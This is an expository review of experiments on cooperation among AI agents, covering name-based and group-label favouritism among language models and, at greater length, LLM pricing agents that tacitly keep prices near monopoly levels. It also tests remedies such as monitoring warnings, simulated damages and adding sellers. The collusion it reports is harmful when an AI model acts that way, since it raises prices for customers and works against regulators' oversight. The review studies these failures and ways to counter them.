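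Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical than proof, though Oesterheld's simulating program does not generally extend to games with three or more players. Several of these designs now exist, and each could have formed a new clique if it cooperated only with its own type. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses this problem. The argument from Löb's theorem carries over at least to FairBot and the simulating program, and the two cooperate with each other.

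### When a model's partner has its own name

Agents built on large language models can't prove anything useful about each other's code. They usually know a partner by a name, a group label or a record of past behaviour. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether the name alone affects how an agent plays.

Two models played 20 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, both received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly. Each point contributed therefore lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.2 and raises the partner's by 0.8. For players who contribute everything or nothing, the payoffs are T = 18, R = 16, P = 10 and S = 8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma that also allows partial contributions.

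GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions described the partner as "another AI agent" in half the games and falsely gave it the model's own name in the other half. They also told each model to put the common good first or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither goal. The models played 100 games for each combination, 3,600 in all.

Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded instructions. The table shows how much the average contribution changed, in points per round, when a model's partner had the same name as it did and both models had the same goal.

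| Model | Common good | No stated goal | Own payoff | Common good, reworded | No stated goal, reworded | Own payoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

These models did not consistently favour their own kind. They gave more to a supposed copy of themselves when instructed to be selfish, and less when instructed to be cooperative. (One sentence in the paper says that giving fell for selfish pairs too, but the paper's figures show a rise.) The selfish result fits an old argument that a player facing its double should cooperate because the double will probably make the same choice, but that argument can't explain why the cooperative models gave less.

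The reworded instructions removed most of the effect. The largest change across the nine combinations of goals was 1.3 points. The second version also omitted the request for reasoning and the reminders of the rules and the partner's name in every round. In the first version, Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repetition, and in one game it counted seven reminders. The original result may therefore be due as much to how the game was presented as to the partner's name.

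### Groups with arbitrary labels

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested newer models in a point-sharing game. Most societies had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a fellow member and an outsider. It then made a series of separate test decisions. The study covered about 4,400 societies and 15 OpenAI models, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave a fellow member minus those it gave an outsider.

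When agents had to give all ten points away, group names alone produced strong favouritism. Median favouritism in the 12 models with a clear effect was about 6 points, but it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. In earlier experiments of this kind, agents gave up nothing by giving, so those experiments probably overstated the effect of group labels.

Experience mattered more once giving had a price. Ten rounds in which members had favoured each other added between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's name. But the history did not have to produce loyalty. Chen replaced it with scripted records of play, and favouritism followed the script:

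| Model | Own group favours itself | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours outsiders | Member was stingy, outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The last column comes closest to a test for a colluding group. Each group had generally favoured its own members, but the outsider in this test had been generous to the agent and the member had not. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the member. Most current models therefore behave more like reciprocators than members of a colluding group, at least when they have a good record of the individual's behaviour. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shifted slightly back towards the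 member when the group labels were visible.

GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in live play, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But it had opened with equal shares, so there was no favouritism to copy. When given a scripted history of favouritism, it copied that too. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 copied hardly any favouritism towards its own group, though it did copy generosity towards outsiders.

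Wording also mattered here, mainly for weaker models. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to −0.1. The effect stayed above 2 points on nine stronger models under all four wordings tested.

### Changing names, groups and records

Hiding both group labels and individual identities can remove favouritism in these societies. When only the labels were hidden, agents still recognised individuals by name. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. New names made little difference while the labels remained visible. Complete anonymity would also stop the stronger models from reciprocating an outsider's generosity. A record of equal sharing reduced favouritism to 1.6 points or less without hiding anyone's identity.

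Moving Chen's agents between groups mostly redirected their favouritism. After a move, agents running on 14 models gave more to strangers from their new group than to those from their old one. Movement weakened favouritism in the simulations by De and colleagues, but Chen's agents could still see a label summarising each group's past behaviour.

Agents on eight models stayed in their groups, accepting none of Chen's 2,304 free offers to change. But agents did leave after their own group mistreated them. In one scripted sequence, two members targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. On 14 of 15 models, between 92% and 100% of agents then gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when they could join a third group. If the other members publicly reprimanded the culprits, the agent's stated attachment to the group recovered more than it did after an apology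 or repayment. In-group policing can apparently keep a group of AI agents together, as well as keep the peace with outsiders.

### Two sellers that cannot talk to each other

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad review, lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as ways groups of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, whereas colluding agents cooperate with each other in ways that harm people outside the group. Price-setting is the best-studied example. Airlines including Delta have begun using generative AI to set some fares.

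In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. The agents set prices at the same time and could not communicate. Each then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. It also received the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

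Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone in a single period, was 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged the monopoly price, 1.92. In prisoner's dilemma terms, each firm earns R = 33.75 a period at the monopoly price and P = 22.29 at the competitive one. If one firm charges the monopoly price, the other can earn about T = 41.2 by cutting its price to 1.66. Grim trigger would therefore keep two firms at the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.39.

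Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Average prices were above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, they were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The added information about sales does not explain the difference, because agents given the first version also answered correctly that lower prices sell more in 20 out of 20 tests.

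The later replications vary in strength. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same market with DeepSeek-V3.1. The last column shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level by the final 50 periods.

| Model and instructions | Runs | Average price | Distance towards monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, second version | 21 | 1.69 | 48% |
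| GPT-5.2, first version | 21 | 1.79 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first version | 7 | 1.73 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second version | 7 | 1.40 | −17% |

Fish and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 test in February 2026, so the problem did not disappear as models improved. But with DeepSeek, whether the sellers charged more or less than the competitive price depended on a few sentences. In a larger set of 21 runs per version, Garra found prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second.

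### Are the high prices collusion?

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. In cartel theory, collusion also requires the threat of a price war. Without that threat, a high price may be a mistake or a habit. Critics have raised this objection to earlier work on Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method, because some of those algorithms stopped exploring before they found that undercutting was profitable.

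The agents' notes provide some evidence of a threat. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are small, but they show that the notes influenced prices.

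The evidence from actual responses is weaker. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent cut its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its rival had cut in the previous period, and roughly half of any change carried over to the next period. The paper doesn't test whether that is enough to deter undercutting, but the market's formula can be used for a rough estimate. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price for one period gains about 7.4. If its rival then responds at the average rate, the firm loses only about 2.6 over the following periods. Undercutting would therefore still be profitable if the measured punishment were the only deterrent, though agents may respond more strongly to a large cut than to the small changes that dominate the average.

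In Garra's replication, the immediate response was slightly smaller, at 0.08, but 92% of a price change carried over. The same calculation gives a loss of about 12, which would be enough to deter undercutting. But Garra warns that prices may simply have stopped moving by then. The agents also responded more strongly under the second version of the instructions, where prices were lower, which is the opposite of what one would expect if punishment were holding prices up.

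Varying sellers' patience is another way to test for collusion, because a threat works only on a seller that values future profit. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long horizons charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged about the competitive price. This is probably the best evidence that high prices depend on the value of future profit and are not just errors. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. That instruction is compatible with a mild preference for early profit and a δ well above 0.39, though, so even perfectly rational sellers could have kept colluding.

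Some high prices are clearly not successful collusion, because the sellers earn less than they would by competing. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers, where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Four GPT-5 nano agents charged 2.62 on average, which was high enough to push their profits below the competitive level. In 4 of their 20 runs, four Gemini agents stayed at 3.00, the price they had all opened at. They described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

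*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes sellers of several goods that divided the market between them without being told to. According to Lee, each seller stopped selling the good that its rival could make more cheaply. Some specialisation of this kind would be efficient even without collusion.

It makes little difference to customers whether agents keep prices high out of habit or because undercutting would be punished. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, since disrupting punishment won't lower prices that never depended on it.

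### Mixing sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested several ways to make collusion harder, starting from the pair of patient agents that charged 22% too much.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent with fixed behaviour | 2% |
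| A larger and a smaller version of the same type of model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Restricting what one seller could observe cut the excess over the competitive price by two thirds, which fits the theory that cartel members need to monitor one another. Using models of different sizes had almost no effect, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed it. Adding a third seller increased the excess, and prices approached the competitive level only when there were five sellers.

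Lee mixed models from different companies, using each company's cheapest model with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% means the monopoly profit.

| Four sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
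| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Agents colluded with different models as well as with copies of themselves. The most profitable market combined Gemini and Claude, and mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than markets where every agent ran the same model. The market with one of each model was much better for customers, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and none of the differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

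The sellers rarely retaliated when a rival undercut them. After period 30, Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only 18% of the time, and Gemini 22%. In mixed markets, this let DeepSeek collect the largest share of the profit by charging slightly less than its partners. Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. It was a little like a tournament servant, though nobody had designed it to help the others. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one that charged less also earned more.

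Field evidence gives more support to mixing. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. The software did not use language models, and the study compared having an algorithm with having none, so it doesn't show that two different AI models would compete.

### Warnings, damages and a new seller

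Garra tested three remedies on the pair of DeepSeek agents whose instructions had produced high prices, with seven runs of each.

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

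The damages worked even though nobody explained them to the agents. In each period, a simulated regulator deducted from the firm's profit the chance of detection multiplied by the firm's accumulated overcharge. The agents saw only their reduced profit, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised a regulator. The damages therefore seem to have worked by making high prices less profitable, rather than by making the agents wary of a regulator.

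The third seller had the largest effect, although it chose its prices at random around the old competitive level. It also took customers from the other two, so Garra cannot separate the effect of disrupting collusion from that of ordinary competition. Keppo and colleagues found higher prices with three patient sellers than with two, so the result probably depends on the third seller not learning to collude.

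Telling agents not to collude has produced mixed results. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini responded to such instructions. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with 90 runs per condition, in which external enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. An owner who profits from high prices also has little reason to put a warning in the prompt or keep it there.

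Damages don't depend on the owner's cooperation, but they are harder to apply outside a simulation. Garra's regulator knew the demand formula and could calculate the competitive price exactly. A real authority would have to estimate that price, and if its estimate were too low, it would fine firms that were competing honestly.
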